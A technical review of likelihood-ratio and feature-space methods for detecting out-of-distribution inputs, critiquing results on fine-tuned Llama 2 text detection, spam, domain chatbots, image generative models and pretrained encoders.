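The fine-tuned model gives "thank you" a higher probability than the command ($2^{-8}$ against $2^{-10}$) because "thank you" has fewer words, so plain likelihood ranks the two in the wrong order. The ratio ranks them correctly, with $S = 2^{-18}/2^{-10} = 1/256$ for the command and $2^{-7}/2^{-8} = 2$ for "thank you". Per-token likelihood would also rank them correctly, at 2 bits per word for the command and 4 for "thank you".

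For most experiments, the team fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. One copy of the weights can therefore serve as both models in the ratio, with the matrices switched on for the fine-tuned model and off for the pretrained one. They used the same LoRA configuration throughout except for the learning rate, trained for 10 to 20 epochs, and kept the version with the lowest validation loss.

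The far-OOD tests used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups, as in-distribution data. Against SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.008 with plain likelihood and 1.000 with the ratio. Results were similar for four other sets of mostly short texts, with plain likelihood between 0.002 and 0.063. Plain likelihood reached 0.755 against IMDB, which contains whole film reviews. The ratio's AUROC was at least 0.995 in all these tests for all three models.

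The near-OOD tests used the ROSTD, SNIPS and CLINC150 datasets. CLINC150 contains requests with 150 intents, plus requests that fit none of them. Zhang and colleagues reran the competing methods on their own splits of the data.

| Dataset | Llama 2 13B, likelihood | Llama 2 13B, ratio | Jin and colleagues | A method that uses labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.965 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
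| SNIPS | 0.942 | 0.995 | 0.963 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.820 | 0.915 | 0.902 | 0.982 |

The ratio had the highest AUROC of the methods that don't use labels. On CLINC150, it still did much worse than the method that uses them, which measures distances to the known classes in a transformer's feature space. At a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate was 0.386 for the ratio and 0.092 for the distance method. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the large number of classes in CLINC150, which makes the labels more informative. This is plausible because a language model fine-tuned on all 150 intents at once has no explicit boundary around any of them, so a new request that resembles several intents may get a fairly high likelihood.

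### Which model supplies the baseline?

These comparisons depend on which model's likelihood the ratio is compared against. Zhang and colleagues write this baseline as $p_\theta(x)$. In the definition of their score, $p_\theta$ is the pretrained model, which would mean that the baseline was never fine-tuned on in-distribution text. But earlier in the paper, $p_\theta$ is a model of the in-distribution data.

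The results on ROSTD suggest that the baseline is the fine-tuned model. A pretrained Llama would probably not assign higher probability to commands about alarms than to other short requests, yet the baseline scores 0.960 with the 7-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.954 that Gangal and colleagues got from an LSTM trained on those commands. This evidence is circumstantial, since the two sets of sentences could also differ in length or style.

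If the baseline is the pretrained model after all, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of dividing, because any gain from fine-tuning alone is counted as a gain from the ratio. The choice of baseline model hardly matters for the far-OOD results, because a newsgroup post has a much lower total likelihood than a single sentence under either model.

### Spam that doesn't look like language

Spam detection is a more practical test. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on legitimate messages from four collections and treated spam as OOD. They repeated the experiment using a second model, fine-tuned on spam, as the background model.

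| Collection | Likelihood, 7B | Ratio, 7B | Likelihood, 13B | Ratio, 13B | Ratio with a spam model, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling (email) | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.534 | 0.933 | 0.998 |
| Enron (email) | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| SpamAssassin (email) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.998 |
| SMS (text messages) | 0.960 | 0.866 | 0.957 | 0.810 | 1.000 |

The ratio detects unfamiliar text much better than plain likelihood on Ling and Enron, but clearly worse on SMS, where it does even worse with the larger model. With the 13-billion-parameter model, the ratio's false positive rate on SMS is 0.761 at a 95% true positive rate, compared with 0.093 for plain likelihood.

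Zhang and colleagues explain that a pretrained language model is a good stand-in for OOD text if that text is ordinary language. Spam often isn't, because spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, and the SpamAssassin emails also contain long technical headers. Suppose a disguised word has a negative log-likelihood of 30 bits under the fine-tuned model and 29 under the pretrained one. With plain likelihood, all 30 bits count as evidence that the text is OOD, but with the ratio, only the 1-bit difference does. If the fine-tuned model has also learned from ordinary text messages to assign odd spellings a higher probability, even that difference may disappear.

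This fits the theory of the ratio but doesn't explain why the ratio works so well on Enron, since email spammers disguised words too. Length could also explain the SMS result, because spam texts are generally longer than personal ones and a score based on total likelihood would flag many of them whatever they contained. The ratio removes much of this advantage. The experiments don't separate the two explanations, and neither accounts for the drop from 0.866 to 0.810 with the larger model.

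With a spam model as the background, the ratio detects spam almost perfectly in all four collections, as the Neyman-Pearson lemma predicts when the second likelihood comes from the right distribution. But the method is then an ordinary classifier trained on both classes, and other such classifiers need much less compute. On the SMS collection, a support vector machine trained on the same labelled data scored 0.997.

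### Questions to specialised chatbots

A company might fine-tune a model to answer questions in one field and want it to decline all others. Zhang and colleagues tested this case with MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 for mathematics, and with two chat models for law and medicine. Because questions are often short and contain little information, they had the fine-tuned model write an answer $a$ to each question $q$. They assumed that its answers to unfamiliar questions would be unreasonable. For example, when asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated that 60% of states have them.

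They then computed four ratios of the pretrained model's likelihood to the fine-tuned model's, for the question alone ($S_q$), the answer alone ($S_a$), the two together ($S_{q,a}$), and the answer given the question ($S_{a|q}$). The OOD questions came from general datasets such as SQuAD 2.0, which has questions about encyclopedia passages, and PIQA, which has questions about how to do everyday physical tasks.

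| Model and in-distribution questions | OOD questions | $S_q$ | $S_a$ | $S_{q,a}$ | $S_{a\mid q}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 7B, competition mathematics | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| | PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| Law model 7B, legal cases | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |
| Medicine model 7B, research questions | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |
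| | PIQA | 1.000 | 0.861 | 1.000 | 0.247 |

The question-only score has an AUROC below 0.5 in ten of the paper's eighteen comparisons. The best score depends on the model, and is usually $S_{a|q}$ for mathematics, $S_a$ for law and $S_q$ for medicine. $S_a$ is the best of the four scores in only three of the eighteen comparisons, all with the law model, although Zhang and colleagues call it consistently the best. They also say its AUROC is always above 0.5, which is true of the results in the main text, but the full results include one comparison at 0.496.

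Part of the trouble may be that developers who fine-tune a model to answer questions often compute the loss only on the answers. If that happened here, fine-tuning did not teach the model the distribution of in-distribution questions, and there is no reason to expect $S_q$ to separate them from other questions.

The answer-based scores have a different problem. The fine-tuned model wrote the answer, so its own likelihood for that answer is naturally high. For any question $q$, averaging over answers sampled from the fine-tuned model gives

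$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_{\theta'}(\cdot|q)}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(a|q)}{p_{\theta'}(a|q)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot|q)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|q)\big)$$

The score $S_{a|q}$ therefore measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's answers to that question. It detects OOD questions only if fine-tuning changed the answers to them less than the answers to familiar questions. This is reasonable to expect but not guaranteed, because MetaMath also turns general questions into arithmetic. The divergence also adds up over the answer's tokens, so if the law model gives brief answers about legal cases and long ones about household tasks, the long answers will have lower scores and look more familiar. This could explain an AUROC of 0.005, although the paper doesn't report answer lengths.

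The law and medicine models are chat models, so the ratio may partly reflect the change from completing text to holding a conversation, as well as any knowledge of law or medicine.

### How much of the gain is text length?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that 20 Newsgroups posts are much longer than the texts in SST-2 and similar datasets, and that language models give shorter texts higher likelihoods. They take this as a reason to use the ratio. But the ratio also depends on length, in a way that happens to help in these experiments.

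If fine-tuning on newsgroup posts lowered the loss by 0.3 nats per token on every text, the model would have learned nothing that distinguishes familiar text from unfamiliar text. A 300-token post would have a log-ratio of −90, and a 20-token sentence would have one of −6. Because a higher score marks a text as OOD, every short sentence would rank as more unfamiliar than every long post. The AUROC would be 1.000, and counting words would give the same result. An AUROC of 0.008 for plain likelihood also suggests a length effect, because reversing the score would give 0.992.

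The IMDB result is better evidence that the ratio detects content. Film reviews are long, and total likelihood gives an AUROC of 0.755, so they aren't easy to detect in the way short texts are. The ratio still separates them perfectly from newsgroup posts. But recognising a newsgroup post may not require much understanding. The posts contain headers, signatures and quotations from other posts unless these are removed first, and some of the quoted posts may be in the training set.

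The comparison omits per-token likelihood. In Jin and colleagues' tests, per-token likelihood from GPT-2 Medium scored 0.989 on ROSTD, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.965 for total likelihood from a model almost forty times as large. The test data may not match exactly, but these results suggest that much of the ratio's advantage over plain likelihood would disappear if both scores accounted for length.

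With two perfect models, the total log-ratio is a better score than the length-normalised one, because a longer text contains more evidence about where it came from. With imperfect models, a small bias per token, harmless in a short message, adds up over a longer text until it outweighs the real evidence. It would be safer to test the method on familiar and unfamiliar texts of similar length.

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, ran such a test on other detectors, which scored texts using the internal activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. He grouped texts by token count and drew equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each group. On the same SMS spam collection, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530 after matching. Another's fell only from 0.890 to 0.828, and a third's rose from 0.528 to 0.805. Matching also changes which messages are tested,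 so these changes are not purely an effect of length. Saghir didn't include the likelihood ratio, but his results show how far length can distort a ranking on this collection, in either direction.

### Does a larger model help?

Zhang and colleagues note that Jin and colleagues had found the ratio from a small model inferior to an encoder, and conclude that the ratio overtakes such methods as models get larger. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of scale, because they don't test the ratio on GPT-2 with the same fine-tuning and data. Zhang and colleagues also used LoRA in most of their experiments, whereas Jin and colleagues used an ordinary fine-tuned copy of GPT-2.

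Comparing the two papers gives mixed evidence. On ROSTD, Llama 2 improved on GPT-2 Medium's AUROC of 0.992 by only 0.002. On SNIPS, the AUROC rises from 0.953 to 0.995. But Jin and colleagues averaged over five random choices of withheld intents, with a standard deviation of 0.022, while Zhang and colleagues withheld only one set, requests about the weather and restaurant bookings, which may be easy to tell from the rest.

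In Zhang and colleagues' results, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters doesn't help. Across the three near-OOD sets and the four spam collections, the larger model is better on two by no more than 0.002, equal on one, and worse on four by up to 0.056. It's also unclear in theory whether a larger model should help. A larger pretrained model fits unfamiliar text better, which helps the ratio, but it also fits in-distribution text better before fine-tuning, which leaves less for fine-tuning to improve. Settling the question would require fine-tuning GPT-2 and several sizes of one newer model family in the same way on the same splits.

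Developers also fine-tune general genome and protein models on one family of organisms or molecules, which gives the same kind of model pair for biological sequences. Ren and colleagues' bacterial data would be a demanding test because their ratio barely detected the closest classes. The fragments are all the same length, so length could not inflate the result. However, many protein models fill in masked positions and therefore give only an approximate likelihood.

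### Had the pretrained model seen the test sets?

Most of these datasets were on the public web long before 2023, and Llama 2's developers didn't publish a list of its training data, so the pretrained model may well have been trained on both the familiar and the unfamiliar test texts. The mixture argument shows that training on in-distribution text doesn't harm the ranking when the models are ideal, but with real models it could make the ranking better or worse.

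If the pretrained model memorised an OOD text and fine-tuning partly erased that memory, the ratio rises and detection looks better than it would on new text. If the pretrained model memorised an in-distribution test text, fine-tuning has little left to improve, so the ratio stays close to 1 and the text looks unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues don't test for either effect, though one could do so with texts written after the pretrained model's training cutoff.

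Researchers who study privacy and copyright use almost the same scores to answer the opposite question, whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Plain likelihood is a poor test, because a model also gives high probability to predictable text it wasn't trained on. One correction divides by the likelihood under a reference model, ideally one that didn't train on the text. Another divides the negative log-likelihood by the size of the text after compression with zlib, and a low ratio suggests memorisation. If two passages each have a negative log-likelihood of 100 bits, but one compresses to 200 bits and the other to 1,000, the second is more likely to be memorised, because repetition can't explain its high likelihood. The task is often harder than OOD detection, since texts inside and outside the training set can come from the same distribution. But if all the texts known to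 be outside the training set are newer than those inside it, a score can appear to detect training data when it is only detecting differences in topic or style, as an OOD detector would.

### Distances in a pretrained encoder

For far-OOD text, much smaller models do as well as the ratio. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, used RoBERTa-base, an encoder with about 125 million parameters, without fine-tuning it. They computed a feature vector for each text and measured both its distance to the $k$-th nearest in-distribution vector and its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest in-distribution class average. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the features normally vary in each direction, and it requires class labels.

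With 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.000 on six of seven OOD sets and 0.990 on the seventh, IMDB. The nearest-neighbour distance did about equally well. The Llama 2 ratio scored 1.000 on the same benchmarks, so we can't tell from them which approach is better. The distances need one pass through a small encoder, while the ratio needs two through a model more than fifty times as large. A user who already runs the fine-tuned model might not mind the extra computation.

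The encoder did much worse on unseen classes within a single collection of news headlines, where the nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.816 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.550. Fine-tuning on the labelled in-distribution classes raised these to 0.925 and 0.877, but lowered the AUROC on the far-OOD pairs. Uppaal and colleagues' explanation is that the features of each domain form their own cluster before fine-tuning, so a text from another domain stands out. Fine-tuning splits the familiar domain into one cluster per class, and unfamiliar texts can then land in the gaps between them. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the ratio on unseen news classes, where its advantage over encoder distances might be clearer.

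Larger language models can supply the features too. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Liu and colleagues in which cosine distance, a measure based on the angle between two feature vectors, detected OOD text well even without fine-tuning, and better after fine-tuning on in-distribution data.

Other recent detectors for language models also use internal features. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) draws boxes around the vectors that a fine-tuned model's LoRA matrices compute from familiar questions, and rejects a new question if its vector falls outside every box. An extra loss during fine-tuning keeps paraphrases of a question close together. The in-distribution data were medical questions. Averaging a text's token vectors can hide differences between texts, since values of 1 and −1 have the same average as 0 and 0. *AP-OOD* (2026) instead learns how to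 weight the tokens, and improves detection for models that summarise or translate.

Distances can fail in much the same way as likelihoods, however. Saghir used nine features that describe how a text's representation changes from layer to layer, and scored each text by its distance from the average normal text. With hateful tweets as the OOD data and lengths matched, the AUROC was 0.444. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples got 0.644 from the same features, so they did contain useful information, but the distance ranked it backwards. For a group of texts with centre $\nu$ and covariance $C$, the average squared distance from the normal centre $\mu$ is

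$$\mathbb{E}\big[d^2\big] = (\nu-\mu)^\top P\,(\nu-\mu) + \mathrm{Tr}(PC)$$

where $P$ is, apart from a small adjustment, the inverse covariance of the normal reference texts. The first term measures how far the group's centre has moved and the second how widely the group is spread. If hateful tweets add 1 for the shift and 6 for the spread, while normal tweets add 0 and 9, the hateful ones are closer to the normal centre on average (7 against 9).

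SVHN is likewise less varied than CIFAR-10. Saghir found reversed rankings for ironic tweets (AUROC 0.435) and, more weakly, for toxic comments on news sites (0.467), but not for spam. When he gave the OOD features the same overall spread as the normal ones, the AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hateful tweets but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam.

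## Can large pretrained image models supply the second model or the features?

Anyone who fine-tunes a language model can use the original as a background model. For images, pretraining can help in two ways. One is to divide by the image's likelihood under a generative model trained on a broad collection of images. The other is to pass each image through a pretrained encoder and model the density of the feature vectors instead of the pixels.

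### A background model for images in general

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020), Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues tested a general background model on a small scale. They argue, as Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh did a year later, that low-level features common to all images dominate the likelihood. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and general images ranked images almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.96.

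In another test, the team mixed pairs of images by combining the strength of each spatial frequency in one image with the phases of the other. The phases mostly determine which objects a viewer sees. Glow's likelihoods for the mixtures had a correlation above 0.8 with those of the images that supplied the strengths but below 0.05 with those of the images that supplied the phases, so they were almost unrelated to what the mixtures showed.

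A version of Glow with fully connected layers, which have no built-in preference for local patterns, fitted Fashion-MNIST much worse than the ordinary version (4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9). But it was much better at detecting MNIST images as out-of-distribution, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.15.

The proposed correction relies on a hierarchy of distributions. Photographs of aeroplanes are a small part of CIFAR-10, which is a small part of all natural images. A model of the broad distribution learns what natural images have in common, so dividing a narrower model's likelihood by the broad model's should leave mainly what is specific to the narrower distribution. Ren and colleagues needed a new background model for each in-distribution dataset, but one general model can be used for many datasets.

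The team trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on a million random pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, then fine-tuned copies on each in-distribution dataset. The ratio therefore compares each copy with the model it was fine-tuned from, as Zhang and colleagues later did with language models. In the table, "general" means trained on the Tiny Images sample, and the AUROCs are averages over three runs.

| In-distribution / OOD | Glow, plain | Glow, PNG-corrected | Glow / general Glow | Glow / general PixelCNN++ | PixelCNN++ / general PixelCNN++ |
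|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.979 | 0.795 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN / LSUN | 0.996 | 0.968 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 | 0.635 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.103 | 0.684 | 0.874 | 0.183 | 0.900 |
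| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 | 0.545 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.810 | 0.191 | 0.876 |

The top three rows are the most encouraging. When the training images are simple and the OOD images complex, subtracting a PNG size hurts detection, but dividing by a matching general model improves on plain likelihood. This evidence suggests that a user could apply the ratio without knowing in advance whether the OOD images will be simpler or more complex than the training images.

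Near-OOD detection remains weak. The ratio scores only 0.668 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and close to chance with the roles reversed. The scores are low even though the general model suits both datasets unusually well, as they are samples from 80 Million Tiny Images. The result on house numbers is more impressive in this respect, because those images come from a different source.

The supplementary figures suggest that the AUROC varies so much because fine-tuning raises the likelihood of in-distribution images much more when they differ from images in general. General Glow needs 3.41 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and the fine-tuned copy needs 3.36, which saves about 154 bits on an image that takes over 10,000. With SVHN as in-distribution data, fine-tuning lowers the bits per dimension from 2.34 to 2.06, which saves about 860 bits per image.

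### A strong background model can reverse the ranking

Dividing Glow's likelihood by that of the general PixelCNN++ lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN to 0.166. The general PixelCNN++ fits photographs much better than Glow does, but its advantage on house numbers is smaller, so dividing by it lowers the scores of the familiar photographs most.

The opposite mismatch did little damage. Dividing the likelihood of a PixelCNN++ fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 by that of a general Glow scored 0.948 on SVHN. The problem therefore seems to arise when the background model is much stronger than the in-distribution model. Training a small specialist model and dividing its likelihood by that of the best large pretrained generator would risk this. Fine-tuning the large model to get the in-distribution model is safer, because the two models then share an architecture and most of their errors.

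Fine-tuning also improved detection directly. For CIFAR-100, a Glow fine-tuned from the general model had an AUROC about 0.06 higher than one trained for just as long on CIFAR-100 alone. The team attributes this to the fine-tuned model being more similar to the general model, which lets their biases cancel better.

A general background model can help even outside its own domain. On brain scans, with one type of MRI image as in-distribution data and three others as OOD, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.533. Dividing it by the likelihood from a general Glow model trained on ordinary pictures raised the AUROC to 0.683. A background model trained on all four types of scan reached 0.783, but its training data included the OOD types.

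Schirrmeister and colleagues got their best results by also using the general images as negative examples. An extra loss trains the in-distribution model to give each general image $x_g$ a lower likelihood than the general model does:

$$L = -\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_g(x_g) - \log p_{\text{in}}(x_g)}{T}\right)$$

Here $p_g$ is the general model, $p_{\text{in}}$ is the in-distribution model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\lambda$ and $T$ are constants. This retraining raised the ratio's AUROC from 0.668 to 0.845 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.939 to 0.986 on SVHN. But plain likelihood under the retrained model did almost as well on SVHN (0.955) and slightly better on CIFAR-100 (0.849), so dividing by the general model's likelihood adds little once the model has learned to reject general images. The CIFAR-100 figure also overstates performance, because the negative examples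 came from the same image collection as CIFAR-100.

### The missing test with large generators

The obvious next step is to fine-tune a large diffusion or image-token model and divide its likelihood by that of the original. A brief literature search found no published test of this ratio, though one may exist. *Exploiting Diffusion Prior for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, on ImageNet photographs for ten epochs. But the training loss measures how closely the model reconstructs each photograph, so the tuned model and the original wouldn't form the ratio the theory requires. Detectors that use the denoising path of a single broad diffusion model, such as the one in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024), don't divide likelihoods either.

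Image-token models would be the simplest test case. Their probabilities are exact, and every image has the same number of tokens, so length can't affect the ranking as it does with text.

For a diffusion model, one would compare denoising errors under the fine-tuned network $\varepsilon_{\theta'}$ and the original $\varepsilon_\theta$:

$$S(x) = \sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t)\|^2 - \|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t)\|^2\Big]$$

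A high score marks an image as OOD. With the true ELBO weights $w_t$, the score is the difference between the two likelihood bounds, so it approximates the log-ratio. Both networks should get the same noise. Suppose one draw of noise gives errors of 102 under the fine-tuned network and 100 under the original, and another gives 90 and 87. With shared noise, the differences are 2 and 3. Scoring the fine-tuned network on the first draw and the original on the second would give a difference of 15, mostly due to chance.

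The log-likelihoods must be precise because the difference between the two models may be small. If fine-tuning saves 154 bits per image, as it did with Glow on CIFAR-10, a random error of 0.01 bits per dimension (31 bits) is a fifth of that difference. A generator pretrained on billions of images may already fit the in-distribution data so well that fine-tuning saves even less.

A convincing experiment would also need to:

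- use the same empty prompt for both models, without guidance
- include OOD images that are simpler than the training data, images that are more complex, and near-OOD classes
- prepare all images in the same way, at the same resolution
- include images newer than the original model's training data
- report the fine-tuned model's plain likelihood, to separate the gain from dividing from the gain from fine-tuning

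### From pixels to features

Schirrmeister and colleagues also found a score that needs no background model. Their Glow model processes an image at three scales and sets aside part of the result at each. Swapping the last part between a photograph and a house number swaps the object in the picture. Using only this last scale's contribution to the likelihood, instead of the full likelihood, raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.088 to 0.929 and on CIFAR-100 from 0.517 to 0.600. The full likelihood obscures the useful signal because the earlier scales contribute far more to the total.

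A pretrained encoder goes further in the same direction. It turns an image into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers that describe its content, and leaves out much of the fine detail that dominates a pixel likelihood. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based OOD Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) builds a detector from this idea in three steps:

1. A pretrained encoder $\phi$ converts each in-distribution training image $x$ into a feature vector $z = \phi(x)$.
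2. A diffusion model learns the distribution of these vectors. It never sees OOD data.
3. For a test image, the detector computes the log-likelihood of $z$ by following the probability-flow equation from $z$ to the noise distribution, and flags the image if the result is low.

The calculation is the same as for pixels, but the diffusion model is much smaller. The encoder can be supervised (trained with class labels) or self-supervised (trained on images alone). The paper evaluates both kinds on large datasets and finds that in-distribution features get high likelihoods and OOD features low ones. Bhuyan (2026) says in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the method works at ImageNet scale and that a version which also uses class labels matches supervised detectors.

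Järve and colleagues tested a similar pipeline on OpenOOD, a benchmark suite with standard data splits. Plain likelihood is the ideal score when OOD data is uniform, and they hoped that features would be closer to uniform than pixels are. The encoder was a ResNet-18, a small classifier trained with labels on the in-distribution data. They tried the full log-density and also the log-density of the path's endpoint under the noise distribution, which leaves out the volume term. The table gives AUROCs as near-OOD / far-OOD averages. All four scores use the same ResNet-18.

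| In-distribution | Full density | Endpoint only | Single Gaussian | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.894 / 0.925 | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.906 / 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.759 / 0.781 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.802 / 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.522 / 0.638 | 0.591 / 0.711 | 0.709 / 0.772 | 0.816 / 0.932 |

With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, the full density scores 0.933 on SVHN, where pixel likelihoods usually score about 0.1. It therefore avoids the usual reversal, in which SVHN images get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. The results get worse as the in-distribution data become more varied. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, near-OOD detection is close to chance, and a single Gaussian does much better than the diffusion model.

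Järve and colleagues conclude that feature-space density is comparable to the state of the art, but their results support this only for CIFAR-10, not for ImageNet-200. They suspect the diffusion model was too small to capture 200 classes, which seems likely because the nearest-neighbour distance did well on the same features. They don't check whether the OOD features are close to uniform, so their experiments don't test the theoretical argument.

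Another of their scores held up better on ImageNet-200, at 0.809 and 0.857. It takes the classifier's five most probable classes for an image, measures the denoising error conditioned on each class at the highest noise level, and calculates how clearly one class stands out. Difficulty in denoising that is shared by all five classes cancels, so it does not affect the score. In this respect the score resembles a likelihood ratio between classes, although it needs labels and uses only one noise level.

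### Which shifts does each encoder miss?

Bhuyan trained density models on the features of three encoders. CLIP learned to match images with captions, DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network. The OOD data included CIFAR-10C, a set of CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption. For comparison, Bhuyan also measured the distance from each test image to its 50th-nearest training image in each encoder's feature space. The first three columns of AUROCs use CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, and the last uses CIFAR-100.

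| Encoder and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C | SVHN, from CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, likelihood | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 | 0.903 |
| CLIP, distance | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 | 0.734 |
| DINOv2, likelihood | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 | 0.642 |
| DINOv2, distance | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 | 0.881 |
| ResNet-50, likelihood | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 | 0.519 |
| ResNet-50, distance | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 | 0.770 |
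| All three, combined likelihoods | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 | 0.806 |

Each encoder's likelihood has a different weak point. CLIP's is weakest on new classes, DINOv2's barely changes when images are corrupted, and ResNet-50's does poorly on both new classes and house numbers. Bhuyan attributes these differences to the encoders. DINOv2's training, for example, encourages it to give a blurred photograph and a sharp one similar features. An encoder can make a shift undetectable, because no score can separate two images that have the same feature vector.

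An encoder's features can contain the information needed to detect out-of-distribution images even when a likelihood score computed from them performs poorly. With DINOv2 features, a distance score detects corrupted images with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with only 0.568 for likelihood. With ResNet-50 features on SVHN, the distance score reaches 0.970 and likelihood reaches 0.762.

Estimation error is part of the reason. Bhuyan trained two models per encoder, one on the raw features and one on the same features, each scaled to zero mean and unit variance. Scaling changes every log-density by the same constant, so two perfect models would rank images identically, and any difference in AUROC can only come from errors in the trained models. With ResNet-50 features, scaling raised the AUROC from 0.926 to 0.981 on CIFAR-10C and from 0.697 to 0.770 on CIFAR-100.

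The entropy problem can also return in feature space, where OOD data that are simple enough still get high plain likelihoods. A set of images is simple in this space if the encoder maps them to similar features, which isn't necessarily true of smooth images. House numbers may be such a set for ResNet-50. Replacing CIFAR-10 with the more varied CIFAR-100 as training data lowered the likelihood's AUROC on SVHN for all three encoders, and for ResNet-50 it fell almost to chance. Higher entropy in the in-distribution features could explain this drop, though a density over 100 classes is also harder to learn. Correlating feature-space likelihood with PNG size, as Serrà and colleagues did for pixels, would show directly how much of the pixel-space bias remains.

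### Taking the strongest alarm

Bhuyan's method, EncMin2L, combines the encoders so that a user needn't know which kind of shift to expect. It converts each log-likelihood into a p-value, here the fraction of held-out in-distribution images with a lower log-likelihood. For each encoder, it keeps the smaller of the p-values from the raw and scaled features. The smaller of two uniform random numbers averages 1/3 instead of 1/2, so a second calibration makes the result uniform again. The final score is the smallest of the three encoders' values.

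An image with values of 0.30 for CLIP, 0.004 for DINOv2 and 0.62 for ResNet-50 gets a score of 0.004. If the encoders were independent, a 5% false alarm rate would require a threshold of $1 - 0.95^{1/3}$, or about 0.017, so the DINOv2 value alone would flag the image as OOD. But the encoders are moderately correlated, so the method sets the threshold from held-out data.

With CIFAR-10 as training data, the combination has an AUROC of at least 0.942 on every OOD set, which no single encoder achieves. Bhuyan also proves that the combined detector catches at least as many OOD images as the best encoder does at the same threshold. But it also raises more false alarms at that threshold. To keep the false alarm rate equal, each encoder has to meet a stricter threshold of about 0.017, and the guarantee no longer applies. Accordingly, the combination's AUROC is below that of the best single likelihood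 in every column of the table.

An encoder that can't detect a shift still adds false alarms. Dropping ResNet-50 raised the combined AUROC on SVHN from 0.951 to 0.963, but lowered it on CIFAR-10C from 0.961 to 0.834. With CIFAR-100 as training data, the combination scored 0.806 on SVHN, well below CLIP's 0.903.

To choose encoders without OOD data, Bhuyan blurs in-distribution images, adds noise, and measures how far the average log-likelihood falls. Ranking the six models by this drop gave the same order as ranking them by AUROC on CIFAR-10C. However, the six models come from only three encoders. CIFAR-10C also contains several kinds of noise and blur, so the method was tested on corruptions similar to the ones it uses.

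The method also gets near-perfect scores on textures and celebrity faces. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Bhuyan enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels a side, which blurs them. If the faces and textures started at a higher resolution, the encoders could have distinguished them from CIFAR-10 partly by sharpness. SVHN and CIFAR-100 don't have this problem, because their images start at the same size as CIFAR-10's.

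### Does a ratio help in feature space?

The feature-space densities above are all plain likelihoods, so they again rely on the uniform assumption, with features in place of pixels. Lin and Gu make this criticism of distance-based detectors for text in *FLatS*. They argue that nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances are suboptimal because these distances estimate only the in-distribution density, and they propose a ratio between the OOD and in-distribution densities of the features. A ratio would also be unaffected by how the encoder stretches its feature space.

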